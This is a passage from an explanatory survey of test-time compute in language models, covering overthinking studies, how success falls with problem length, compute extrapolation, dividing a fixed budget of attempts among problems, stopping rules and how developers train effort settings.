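Hex offers a cleaner comparison, because the same search program can run for any length of time. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a 15-fold cut in search compute for the same strength of play, down to a search of a single position. Jones suggests that training takes so much more compute than search because it has to improve play across all positions, while search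 deals only with the current one.

Because the program trains once but searches at every move, the best balance between training and search depends on how much it will play. At Jones's exchange rate, training with ten times as much compute reduces total compute only if search across all games would otherwise use at least about ten times the original training compute.

Developers of today's leading models rarely publish the training details needed to calculate similar figures. The closest estimate comes from AISI, which measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. On cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the smaller budget were doubling every 4.7 months.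 A sevenfold rise is 2.8 doublings, so the twentyfold increase in budget had the same effect as roughly 13 months of progress at that pace.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of rising compute. Models may be doing larger tasks, which would also have cost more to give to a person, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Rising budgets therefore do not always mean that models are using compute less efficiently. In AISI's data, an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. This helps explain why scores on such tasks rise smoothly with the budget, since each increase brings another group of longer tasks within reach.

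### When longer thinking makes answers worse

A model can reach the right answer and then reason its way to a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish this harmful overthinking from verbose overthinking, in which the model continues reasoning but still gives the right answer. They cut off chains of thought after each step and made the model answer immediately. In tests of five models on questions about images, stopping at the first step that gave the right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average.

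No real system could follow this rule, because it requires knowing the right answer. It also exaggerates the benefit of stopping early, since a model that answers after each of 20 steps has 20 chances to be right and may be right once by luck. Caldarella and colleagues respond that lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, yet harmful overthinking was more common on open ones (24% compared with 11%). Pure guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model that wavers between two plausible answers could produce the same result.

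In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and programming. They cut each chain of reasoning about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after the point of highest accuracy, and final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

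The nine-point loss may be an overestimate, because the researchers picked the peak from many noisy measurements. Suppose a model is right half the time at each of 33 cuts, about the number in an average chain, so further thinking changes nothing. With 16 answers at each cut, the highest measured accuracy would still be about 75% on average, and the model would seem to lose 25 points by the end. The measured loss was largest, at 17 points, on difficult science questions and smallest, at 1.8 points, on a set of mathematics problems that these models usually solve, where chance affects measured accuracy less. The evidence of wasted effort is stronger, since most later steps left accuracy unchanged.

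In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. One task asks how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but the prompt also includes irrelevant probabilities or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right without extended reasoning, but on prompts with irrelevant mathematics its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. It often considered the simple answer in its chain of thought, then returned to the distracting details.

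Familiar wording could also mislead the models. One question stated that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday problem and tried to solve that instead of answering "one". In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

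These experiments compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. In some, the researchers asked for more or less reasoning, so a drop in accuracy is good evidence that the longer reasoning caused it. In others, they drew five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. Accuracy often dropped more in the second kind, as when R1 fell from 70% to 30% on the fruit questions with five distractions. But a model may write more because it is already confused, so those drops do not show that the extra length caused the errors.

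Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. Their results show that longer reasoning can make answers worse, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Why larger problems are so much harder

Extra thinking also has to make up for the added chances of error in a longer solution. These risks compound, as in the earlier example of a fifty-step chain of thought. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that when all n steps must be right and each independently fails with probability ε, the probability of success is at most e^(−εn).

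Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether real models follow this pattern. They gave five models trained on R1's reasoning four simple tasks, such as adding a list of numbers or checking whether brackets match, with up to 500 items. Success fell roughly as e^(−n/ν), where n is the number of items and ν is a length that depends on the model, and then levelled off. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and about 364 for the largest, with 70 billion. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6. Larger models were more reliable but did not use fewer tokens per solution.

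These figures suggest when repeated attempts can replace a larger model. The largest model has about 47 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each of its attempts takes about 47 times as much compute. The table gives the average number of attempts per success for addition, using only the exponential term and assuming a perfect verifier.

| Numbers to add | Smallest model | Largest model | Ratio |
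|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 6 |
| 100 | 44 | 1.3 | 34 |
| 200 | 1,950 | 1.7 | 1,100 |

Up to about 100 numbers, the small model uses less compute even though it needs more attempts. At 200 numbers, the large model uses far less, because each added number multiplies the attempts the small model needs, while the large model's extra compute per attempt stays the same. These results fit what Snell and colleagues found when they compared model sizes on easy and hard problems.

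Addition is an artificial task for a language model, and all five models learned from the same teacher. But *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports that success also falls roughly exponentially with human solving time on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The pattern is less obvious there because a single insight can replace a long calculation. The decline can also be slower for a model that corrects its mistakes, since a failed step no longer ruins the solution.

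Writing more does not guarantee such repairs. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logic problems of increasing depth and found that Qwen3.5 kept writing longer chains without necessarily reaching better answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed below 20,000 tokens at every depth.

### Scaling beyond the compute used in training

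A model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a training task might keep improving when given a million at test time, or it might gain nothing from the extra tokens. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation. Tillman believes that o1 and R1 were not capable of it, and that AI companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

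Tillman says a method shows compute extrapolation if its performance keeps improving when it uses more than N compute on a task at test time. At least 99% of the training compute must go to tasks that each use no more than N. The threshold is below 100% so that a single unusually long training task doesn't change whether a method qualifies.

He measures its strength in two ways. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, so a system that stops improving at 20N has a ceiling of 20. The slope is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts, so a slope of 1 means the trend continued unchanged. If a model scores 50% at N and the trend predicts 60% at 10N, an actual score of 58% gives a slope of 0.8.

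Small systems are clear examples because their training is public. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) confirms that Jones trained every Hex network with searches of 64 positions. The networks still played better with larger searches of up to 512. Snell and colleagues trained their model on at most four earlier answers, and it improved over 64 revisions. But the model saw only its four latest answers at a time, so each revision looked much like those in training. A system may sustain a long run more easily if it can divide the run into stretches like those it was trained on. Tillman expects better management of what a model keeps in context, along with larger teams of agents, to raise both the ceiling and the slope.

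The evidence for current models is less direct. In March 2026, AISI wrote that until recently, larger token budgets had rarely changed the results of its cybersecurity tests, because many models soon lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes. In its later tests, models solved about 8% of the narrower cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and the latest models were still improving above 100 million. Newer models also gained more from a given increase than older ones. One recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, making progress that earlier models could not.

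Budgets of this size are far above R1-Zero's limit of 65,536 tokens per answer. But outsiders do not know how much compute today's models used on each training task. If a company now trains on tasks of 50 million tokens, a model that improves up to that budget shows no compute extrapolation. The change AISI observed could come from longer training tasks, extrapolation, or both.

The gains also depend on the kind of task. They appear strongest in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics, where an agent can check its work and recover from errors. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, despite higher average scores.

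Nobody yet knows how reliably short runs can predict the results of long ones. This matters for safety testing because a test that stops while scores are still rising gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. People may still gain more than agents from additional time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judges that for most tasks today, agents' scores level off sooner than people's as spending increases, but says this could change.

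## Dividing a fixed budget among many problems

A model that works through a whole benchmark, or a night's list of software bugs, usually has one compute budget for all the problems together. Snell and colleagues varied the method with a problem's difficulty but gave every problem the same amount of compute. A system could also vary the amount. An even split wastes compute on easy problems, which need only an attempt or two. The compute saved on them should not necessarily go to the hardest problems, because attempts at a problem that stays unsolved are wasted too.

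### The value of one more attempt

Suppose that a system must decide in advance how many attempts to make at each problem, and that a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. With k attempts already planned at a problem with pass rate p, one more has the marginal value given earlier:

p(1 − p)^k

As problems get harder, the first factor falls and the second rises, so their product is greatest at an intermediate pass rate, p = 1/(k + 1). After nine attempts, for example, a tenth helps most on a problem with a 10% pass rate, where it adds 3.9 percentage points to the chance of a solution. It adds only 0.1 points at a pass rate of 50%, because the first nine attempts have almost certainly solved the problem, and 0.1 points at a pass rate of 0.1%, because the tenth attempt will almost certainly fail.

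Each attempt at a problem adds less than the one before, so a greedy rule finds the best plan. The system gives each attempt to the problem where it would add the most, until the budget runs out. Moving an attempt to another problem afterwards would not improve the plan, because it would add the same or less there.

The table applies the rule to three problems with pass rates of 50%, 10% and 0.1%.

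| Total attempts | Best split (50%, 10%, 0.1%) | Problems solved on average | Solved with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6, 24, 0 | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 10, 45, 45 | 2.03 | 2.00 |
| 3,000 | 14, 72, 2,914 | 2.95 | 2.63 |

The first attempt at the hardest problem adds 0.1 points. Each attempt at the other two problems adds more than that until they have had 9 and 44 attempts, so the hardest problem should get no attempts when the budget is 53 or less. Nearly every attempt beyond 53 should go to the hardest problem. The intuition that harder problems should get more attempts is therefore badly wrong for a budget of 30 attempts and nearly right for 3,000, with the same model and problems.

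Under the best plan, the number of attempts per problem rises and then falls as problems get harder. Suppose the budget covers every attempt that adds at least one percentage point to the chance of solving its problem. A problem with a 50% pass rate then gets 6 attempts, one at 10% gets 22, one at 2.7% gets 37, one at 1.5% gets 27, and any problem below 1% gets none. A larger budget lowers the one-point threshold and moves the peak towards harder problems.

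This principle is much older than language models. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) traces it to search theory, citing a 1957 paper by Bernard Koopman on how to distribute searching effort and L. D. Stone's 1975 book *Theory of Optimal Search*. A typical problem in search theory is finding a lost object that could be in any of several areas. The longer the searchers have spent in one area, the less another hour in it is likely to achieve. They should always search where the next hour adds most to the chance of finding the object, and skip the least promising areas if time is short. Researchers also use this principle when they schedule programs for solving logic puzzles or pay crowds of people to label data.

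### What difficulty-based rules lose

Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing test-time compute unevenly among problems. In a first pass, Bae counted 98 that divided repeated attempts among problems. Of the 46 that specified how attempts vary with difficulty, 32 gave harder problems more attempts. Under a stricter definition, which excluded any method that reduces attempts on hopeless problems, at least 13 papers gave the hardest problems the most attempts. These counts are approximate because language models did much of the screening and classification, and a second round of classification agreed with the first on only 41 of 50 papers.

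One published rule gives each problem enough attempts to reach a target chance of success, such as 95%, up to a cap. For a 95% target, the number needed is log(0.05)/log(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The three problems above need 5, 29 and 2,995 attempts. With a budget of 30, the cap has to be about 12, and a split of 5, 13 and 12 solves 1.73 problems on average. This is 0.07 more than an even split solves, or 27% of the 0.24 gain from the best split. With a budget of 3,000, the rule achieves 76% of the best split's gain.

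Bae measured the same share on real problems by replaying stored attempts, mostly the 10,000 per problem that Brown and colleagues published. Each rule had the true pass rates and an average of 16 attempts per problem to allocate. The table also shows a cruder rule, which sorts problems into three tiers and gives them attempts in the ratio 21:30:45. A negative share means the rule did worse than an even split.

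| Problems and model | Average pass rate | Attainable gain (points) | Captured by the 95% rule | Captured by tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% | −34% |
| Programming contests, Llama-3-8B | 2.1% | 4.8 | 1% | 0% |
| Competition mathematics, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% | −34% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% | 15% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% | 32% |
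| School word problems, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% | 28% |

The budget matters as much as the difficulty. Bae multiplied the average number of attempts by the average pass rate. When the product was 4 or more, the 95% rule captured at least half of the gain, and when it was 1.5 or less, the rule captured at most 13%. No test set fell in between. Eight of the 13 papers report enough to calculate the product, and in five of them it is between about 4 and 17 for the easier settings, where their rules were probably close to optimal. The losses come from applying such a rule to much harder problems or with a much smaller budget.

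### Taking turns, and what a good prior adds

A system with a reliable verifier can check each attempt and drop a problem once it is solved, so it does not have to plan every attempt in advance. The next attempt at an unsolved problem is then worth p, because the system knows the attempt is still needed. If the system knew the pass rates, it would work on the easiest unsolved problem until it was solved, then move to the next. With 30 attempts, this would solve an average of 1.97 of the three problems in the example, compared with 1.90 for the best fixed plan.

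If the system knows nothing about the individual problems, it can do no better than give each unsolved problem one attempt per round. Every failure makes a problem look slightly harder, so the next attempt is always most likely to succeed on the problem with the fewest failures. To do better, the system needs a prior, meaning advance information about which problems are more likely to be solved.

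Bae tested priors with a method called Thompson sampling. The system draws a pass rate at random from each unsolved problem's range of plausible values, then attempts the problem with the highest draw. A failure shifts that problem's range downwards. The prior sets the starting ranges, using a related model's past results on the same problems. On competition mathematics with Pythia-1.4B and 16 attempts per problem, taking turns solved 14% of the problems and Thompson sampling with the prior solved 27%. Without the prior, Thompson sampling did about as well as taking turns. Two other policies gave similar results to Thompson sampling both with and without the prior, so the prior mattered far more than the choice among these three policies.

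The rise from 14% to 27% is close to a best case. The prior came from Pythia-6.9B, a larger model of the same family, which ranked the problems by difficulty in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order). When Bae added noise that lowered the correlation to 0.67, the gain fell from 12 points to 4. The gain disappeared at a correlation somewhere between 0.4 and 0.3.

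Sources of information that needed less compute seldom did better than that. Gemini and Claude rated the problems' difficulty from their text and largely agreed with each other, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.40 with the Pythia models' pass rates. The ratings matched Llama-3-70B's results much more closely, which suggests that a problem's text indicates how hard it is for strong models but not for weak ones. Using the ratings as a prior for the Pythia models added at most 1.7 points. The information gained by first making 16 attempts with a smaller model did not justify the compute those attempts used.

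The gain also depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. With Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 11.1 points when the verifier made no mistakes, 6.7 when it accepted 2% of wrong answers, and 0.6 when it accepted 5%. At 5%, a problem the model cannot solve has a 56% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted within 16 attempts. The problem then leaves the queue, so taking turns also stops using attempts on it, and the prior loses its advantage. Both methods return many wrong answers at this rate. Rejecting 20% of right answers did not reduce the gain.

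Most of this evidence comes from replayed attempts by models that are now old and small. Bae also generated new attempts with Qwen2.5 models from 2024. With the weakest, which has 0.5 billion parameters, a prior raised the share of problems solved by 2.4 points at four attempts per problem and had no clear effect at 16. With a stronger model, taking turns solved 91% of the problems, and the prior lowered this by 4.2 points because it withheld attempts from the few problems that still needed them. Mixing the prior with the average for all problems largely removed this loss.

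A prior of this kind requires earlier runs on the same problems. Developers have records of such runs when they rerun a benchmark for each new model or train a model repeatedly on the same problems with reinforcement learning, but a person asking a new question has none.

### Estimating pass rates for new problems

A system can try to predict a new problem's pass rate from the question alone. *Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns to predict how much each further attempt would add and combines these predictions with the greedy rule. According to Bae, the method saved between nothing and 10% on a full set of chat requests, and 25% to 40% on a subset made up of the requests whose answers varied most and least in quality.

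Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that dividing a budget requires estimating the model's pass rate on each question, whereas most research on models' confidence concerns whether one particular answer is right. If a model answers a question correctly in 70% of attempts, the ideal score for budgeting is 0.7. Judged against single answers, which are either right or wrong, that score would still have an average squared error of 0.21. Yang and colleagues instead compare each score with the share of correct answers among 100 attempts, and call the match between them capability calibration.

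They compared several ways of producing such scores. The simplest is to ask the model how likely it is to solve the question. Another is a probe, a small formula applied to the model's internal numbers after the model has processed the question. This takes less compute than writing one token. A third is to draw several full answers and measure how often they agree, which takes more compute than answering the question once.

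On a set of competition mathematics problems, probes had average squared errors of 0.02 to 0.05 on three models, while random scores had errors of about 0.3. Asking a model for its confidence worked best for gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on AIME questions was less accurate than random numbers. When Yang and colleagues used the scores to divide a budget for gpt-oss-20b on the same mathematics problems, both probes and stated confidence did better than an even split.

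These results look more favorable than Bae's to priors that take little compute, and problem difficulty may explain part of the difference. When pass rates are low, the mistakes that matter most can produce very small squared errors. If the true pass rate is 0.1% and the estimate is 2%, the squared error is about 0.0004. But a plan that allows every attempt adding at least one percentage point to the chance of solving a problem would allocate 35 attempts based on the estimate and none based on the true rate.

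### Learning how to divide the budget

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, train a program to imitate the best division. They first draw 48 answers to each training question and measure how accurate a majority vote is with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers. They then set a price λ per answer and choose, for each question, the number b that maximises

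accuracy(b) − λb

A higher penalty per answer leads to fewer answers, so the method adjusts the penalty until the average number of answers matches the budget. A small classifier then learns to predict the number chosen for each question from easily computed features, such as the question's length, and from one quick call to the model. The best division again followed an upside-down U, with one answer each for easy and intractable questions and more for those in between.

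With an average budget of two answers on competition mathematics, the learned division raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 51.7% to 56.2%, and the computed optimum reached 57.1%. The paper's headline result, a 12.8% relative improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, is less fair to the even split because it comes from a budget of three answers. The even split could use only two of them, since three was not among the options. Two answers are also a poor basis for a vote because any disagreement is a tie, and DeepSeek-V3 was no more accurate with two than with one. A better baseline is a random division with an average of three answers, which reached 53.4% for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 57.5% for the learned division.

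Zhai and colleagues report that the classifier chose the optimal number of answers for at least 91% of questions. In a further test over ten random divisions of the data, it did so 82% of the time, compared with 75% for always choosing a single answer. The classifier therefore learned something useful, but its high rate of optimal choices makes the task look easier than it is.

A simpler method, from *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026), needs no training. It draws two answers to every question and treats disagreement between them as a sign of difficulty. The general version estimates a pass rate from the disagreement and applies the greedy rule. With only two answers per question, this means stopping where they agree and dividing the remaining budget evenly among the other questions. For example, with four questions and a budget of 16 answers,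 if the answers disagree on two questions, those two get six answers each and the others keep two each.

Across five models and five benchmarks, the method raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points over an even split. It mistakenly stops trying a question if both answers contain the same error. It also gives a hopeless question, to which the model gives a different wrong answer every time, as many extra attempts as a promising one.

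### Whether models ration their own compute

These methods might be unnecessary if a reasoning model could read a list of problems and divide its effort sensibly. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The model saw every question and its point value at once, and had one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could work in any order, skip questions or return to them. The prompt stated the total budget but gave no running count of the tokens used.

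Fan and colleagues built 50 exams of each length and gave them to seven models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4. They varied the order and point values of the same questions to separate the effects of position, difficulty and value. To estimate how much work each model did on each question, they split its written reasoning wherever the model named a question.

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran out of tokens. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions on five-question exams and 40% on 20-question exams. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on about 4.5 questions whether the exam had 10 or 20. Point values had little effect on effort, with correlations between the two of 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 on the three exam lengths.

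Working in order is reasonable when all questions are worth the same and nobody knows which are hard. Stronger evidence of poor rationing comes from comparing the questions the models chose with the best choices. To identify the best choices, Fan and colleagues let each model solve every question separately with a generous budget, then ranked the questions by points per token used. On ten-question exams with random point values, the models' choices overlapped with the best choices by 59%, exactly the overlap expected by chance, and with the earliest questions by 76%. About a third of all reasoning tokens went to questions that the model had failed even with the generous budget.

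When the easiest questions were worth the most, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower on average if those questions came last than if they came first. The other models mostly avoided this loss. Qwen3-32B even tended to start with the later, more valuable questions, so at least one model took value into account in this condition.

Telling the models to plan how to divide their budget helped them reach more questions but not choose better ones. On the longest exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on 54% of questions, up from 40%. They still worked mostly in page order, and the link between effort and point value weakened.

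An even split gives each question its own prompt and an equal share of the tokens. The models' own division beat this by 2.6 points with five questions, roughly matched it with ten, and lost by 5.0 points with 20, where all seven models did worse. Some of that loss may come from interference between the 20 questions when they share one text, which separate prompts avoid. Fan and colleagues did not test the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may divide a budget better. For the models they did test, a developer with a long list of problems would do better to divide the budget outside the model.

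### Problems of unequal worth

The greedy rule extends to problems of unequal importance. If solving a problem is worth v and each attempt takes c units of compute, the next attempt is worth v · p(1 − p)^k / c per unit. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, treats dividing the budget as a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. Here, the system picks one level of compute for each query and keeps the total within the budget.

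The earlier advice can reverse when some problems are worth more than others. Suppose that solving the problem with the 0.1% pass rate is worth 100 times as much as solving either of the others. With 30 attempts, the best split changes from 6, 24 and 0 to 3, 1 and 26. The system will still fail at the hardest problem 97% of the time, but the small chance of success is worth more than a nearly certain solution to the 10% problem. Someone who hopes for one important result may therefore be right to spend most of a budget on a problem the model will probably fail to solve. However, the best split now depends on the product of two uncertain numbers, the worth and the pass rate, and a mistake in either changes it.

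### Attempts that inform each other

The formula assumes that every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success. GenCorrect breaks this assumption when it uses rejected programs to write new ones. An attempt that will probably fail can still be worth making because it can improve the next one. Suppose a first attempt succeeds only 1% of the time, but a second attempt with the judge's verdict on the first succeeds 40% of the time. The greedy rule is based only on the next attempt's 1% chance, so a system using it may never start on the problem. To avoid this, the system would have to compare whole sequences of attempts.

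Solving one problem can also help with another. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes a system that first tries every question, then returns to the unsolved ones and shows the model its answers to similar questions. In a preliminary test on 198 science questions, building prompts from similar questions raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer in eight attempts from 85.9% to 87.9%. The main experiments used the true answers to decide which questions were solved. Those answers would not be available in practice, but the method also worked when a second model judged the answers instead.

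Starting with easy problems can help because their solutions may make other problems easier to solve. If solving one problem raises the pass rate of a second from 1% to 3%, and the second will get 20 attempts, its chance of being solved rises from 18% to 46%. Solving the first problem then adds 1.27 to the expected number of problems solved, instead of one.

### Problems that may have no reachable solution

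With an unsolved conjecture, or a bug that nobody has reproduced, the pass rate may be zero. Bae's account of taking turns suggests how to handle this, because it treats every failure as evidence. Suppose that a problem has a 50% chance of being beyond the model entirely, and otherwise has a pass rate of 1%. After n failures, the probability that the model can solve it is

0.99^n / (1 + 0.99^n)

This probability starts at 50% and falls to 27% after 100 failures and 5% after 300. If the system could instead work on a problem with a known pass rate of 0.1%, it should switch after 219 failures, when the next attempt's chance of success drops below 0.1%. Trying the doubtful problem just to learn about it has no extra value here, because a failure can only lower its estimated chance of success and a success ends the work.

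The calculation depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the chance that the model can solve the problem were 5% instead of 50%, the first attempt would have a 0.05% chance of success, and the system should never try the problem. For benchmark questions, past runs can supply that estimate. No model has a record of solving a problem that is still open, so someone has to judge how hard the problem is, and that judgement determines whether the system makes 219 attempts or none.

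## Deciding how long to think: stopping rules and effort settings

A system working on a problem must decide after each step whether to take another. In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that it should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in its final choice exceeds the loss from thinking longer. They called the difference the value of computation.

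Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, tested the rule on a problem small enough to work by hand. An agent predicts whether a share price will rise or fall, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Each step of thinking yields one piece of evidence pointing up or down. The chance that it points up equals the chance that the price will rise, and the agent starts by treating every value of that chance as equally likely. After u pieces pointing up and d pointing down, the agent's probability of a rise is (u + 1)/(u + d + 2).

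| Evidence for each side | Chance that the best prediction is right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 to 0 | 2/3 | 0.33 |
| 2 to 0 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| 1 to 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 3/5 | 0.20 |

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.03. The first step raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.33, so it is worth taking. Two thirds of the time, the second piece of evidence agrees with the first and the expected reward rises to 0.50. Otherwise it falls to 0. The average is still 0.33, so the second step gains nothing on its own. But if the first two pieces disagree, the agent can take a third step, which raises the expected reward in that case from 0 to 0.20. This plan has an expected reward of 0.40, a gain of 0.067. Its expected penalty is 0.04, because the agent always takes the second step and takes the third a third of the time. The gain is larger than the penalty, so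 the agent should keep thinking after the first step.

A rule that looks only one step ahead would have stopped after the first step. Such a rule works when each step adds less than the one before, as with independent attempts at a known pass rate, but it stops too early when steps are useful only in combination.

### Thinking about whether to think

Working out that plan took more arithmetic than making the prediction. More generally, Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than solving the original problem. If a system must first decide whether to think, it could also consider whether making that decision is worthwhile, and so on without end.

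The usual reply is to settle the matter in advance. Russell and Subramanian judge a whole program by how well it performs on its hardware, over all the situations it will face, instead of asking whether it made the ideal decision about each step. A program can then use a crude, quick estimate of whether to continue, and its designers do the lengthy reasoning once. Callaway and colleagues had a program learn such an estimate from practice, as a weighted combination of the value of one more step, the value of knowing everything, and the penalty for computing. On the prediction problem, it scored at most about 5% below the best possible policy and averaged 20% above the one-step rule. The same approach extends to agents that operate software. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) penalizes looking at the screen and checking results as well as reasoning, because they also delay the outcome.

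A learned estimate ends the regress, but it may be wrong on problems unlike those in its training.

### Networks that learn when to stop

Alex Graves's 2016 method, adaptive computation time, builds the stopping decision into a recurrent network. After each pass, the network produces a halting value between 0 and 1, and it stops once these values add up to about 1. Its output is an average over the passes, weighted by their halting values, except that the last pass gets whatever weight is left to bring the total to 1. Training penalises the number of passes plus this leftover weight.

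A tiny change in a halting value can make this penalty jump, as *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) shows. Suppose every halting value after the first is a third. If the first is slightly above a third, the network stops after three passes and the penalty is about 3.33. If it is slightly below, the network needs a fourth pass and the penalty is about 4. Gradient descent relies on the penalty's slope, which doesn't reflect the jump.

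*PonderNet* (2021) avoids the problem by treating the halting value as the probability of stopping after the current pass if the network has not already stopped. If the value is always 0.2, the network stops after one pass 20% of the time, after two 16% of the time and after three 12.8% of the time. Training computes an answer after each of many passes and averages their errors, weighting each by the probability of stopping at that pass. Each answer therefore has to be good by itself, whereas Graves's method blends the passes into one answer.

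### Cutting a chain of thought short or extending it

A developer can control how long a model reasons by adding or removing the token that ends its chain of thought. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) called this budget forcing in *s1*. To shorten the reasoning, a program inserts the end token at a chosen limit, and the model has to answer. To lengthen it, the program removes the end token and adds the word "Wait", which usually makes the model keep reasoning. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 worked examples, and forcing it to continue raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two of the contest's 30 problems.

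Later work suggests that adding "Wait" does little. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most or all of the rise in accuracy with length to cutting the reasoning off, which makes the shorter answers worse. Adding "Wait" a fourth time raised the s1 model's score, but adding it a fifth time lowered it. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tried the same method on a small Qwen model after training it with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The model wrote more, but its accuracy did not start rising with length again.

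Another approach is to stop once a confidence estimate is high enough. Adaptive self-consistency draws one answer at a time until the estimated probability that the leading answer would remain the most common with further sampling reaches, say, 95%. If it compares only the two leading answers and starts from a uniform prior, four identical answers in a row are enough, as are six against one. This saves compute on easy questions, but with the weak model in the bat-and-ball example, it would usually stop at the wrong answer, 10 cents.

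### How developers train effort settings

An effort setting is a user's or developer's control over how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models come in three sizes, each with five or six settings, as Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, notes. The names are similar across companies, but the methods behind them differ. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, summarise what developers of openly available models have disclosed:

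- OpenAI trained gpt-oss to respond to effort keywords in its instructions.
- Qwen3 has a thinking budget, which a program enforces by interrupting the reasoning.
- DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and then trained DeepSeek-V4 on their outputs.
- Moonshot penalises Kimi K3 when it exceeds a token budget for the problem, and the budget also covers the text it writes to operate tools.
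- Thinking Machines Lab gives its model Inkling an effort value during reinforcement learning and charges it a price per token.

Penalizing each token during training teaches a model a version of Russell and Wefald's rule. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, and a model is right 50% of the time after 2,000 tokens, 70% after 8,000 and 80% after 32,000. The table shows the expected reward minus the total token penalty.

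| Price per 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.38 | −0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

When training applies a penalty per token, the shortest answer is the best choice at the highest penalty, and the longest is the best choice at the lowest. Training one model with several penalties, each with its own label, can therefore give it low, medium and high effort settings. A penalty that applies only above a token budget gives the model no reason to save tokens below that budget. Neither kind of training ensures that a higher effort setting does at least as well as a lower one on every problem.

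### Defaults, adaptive thinking and routing

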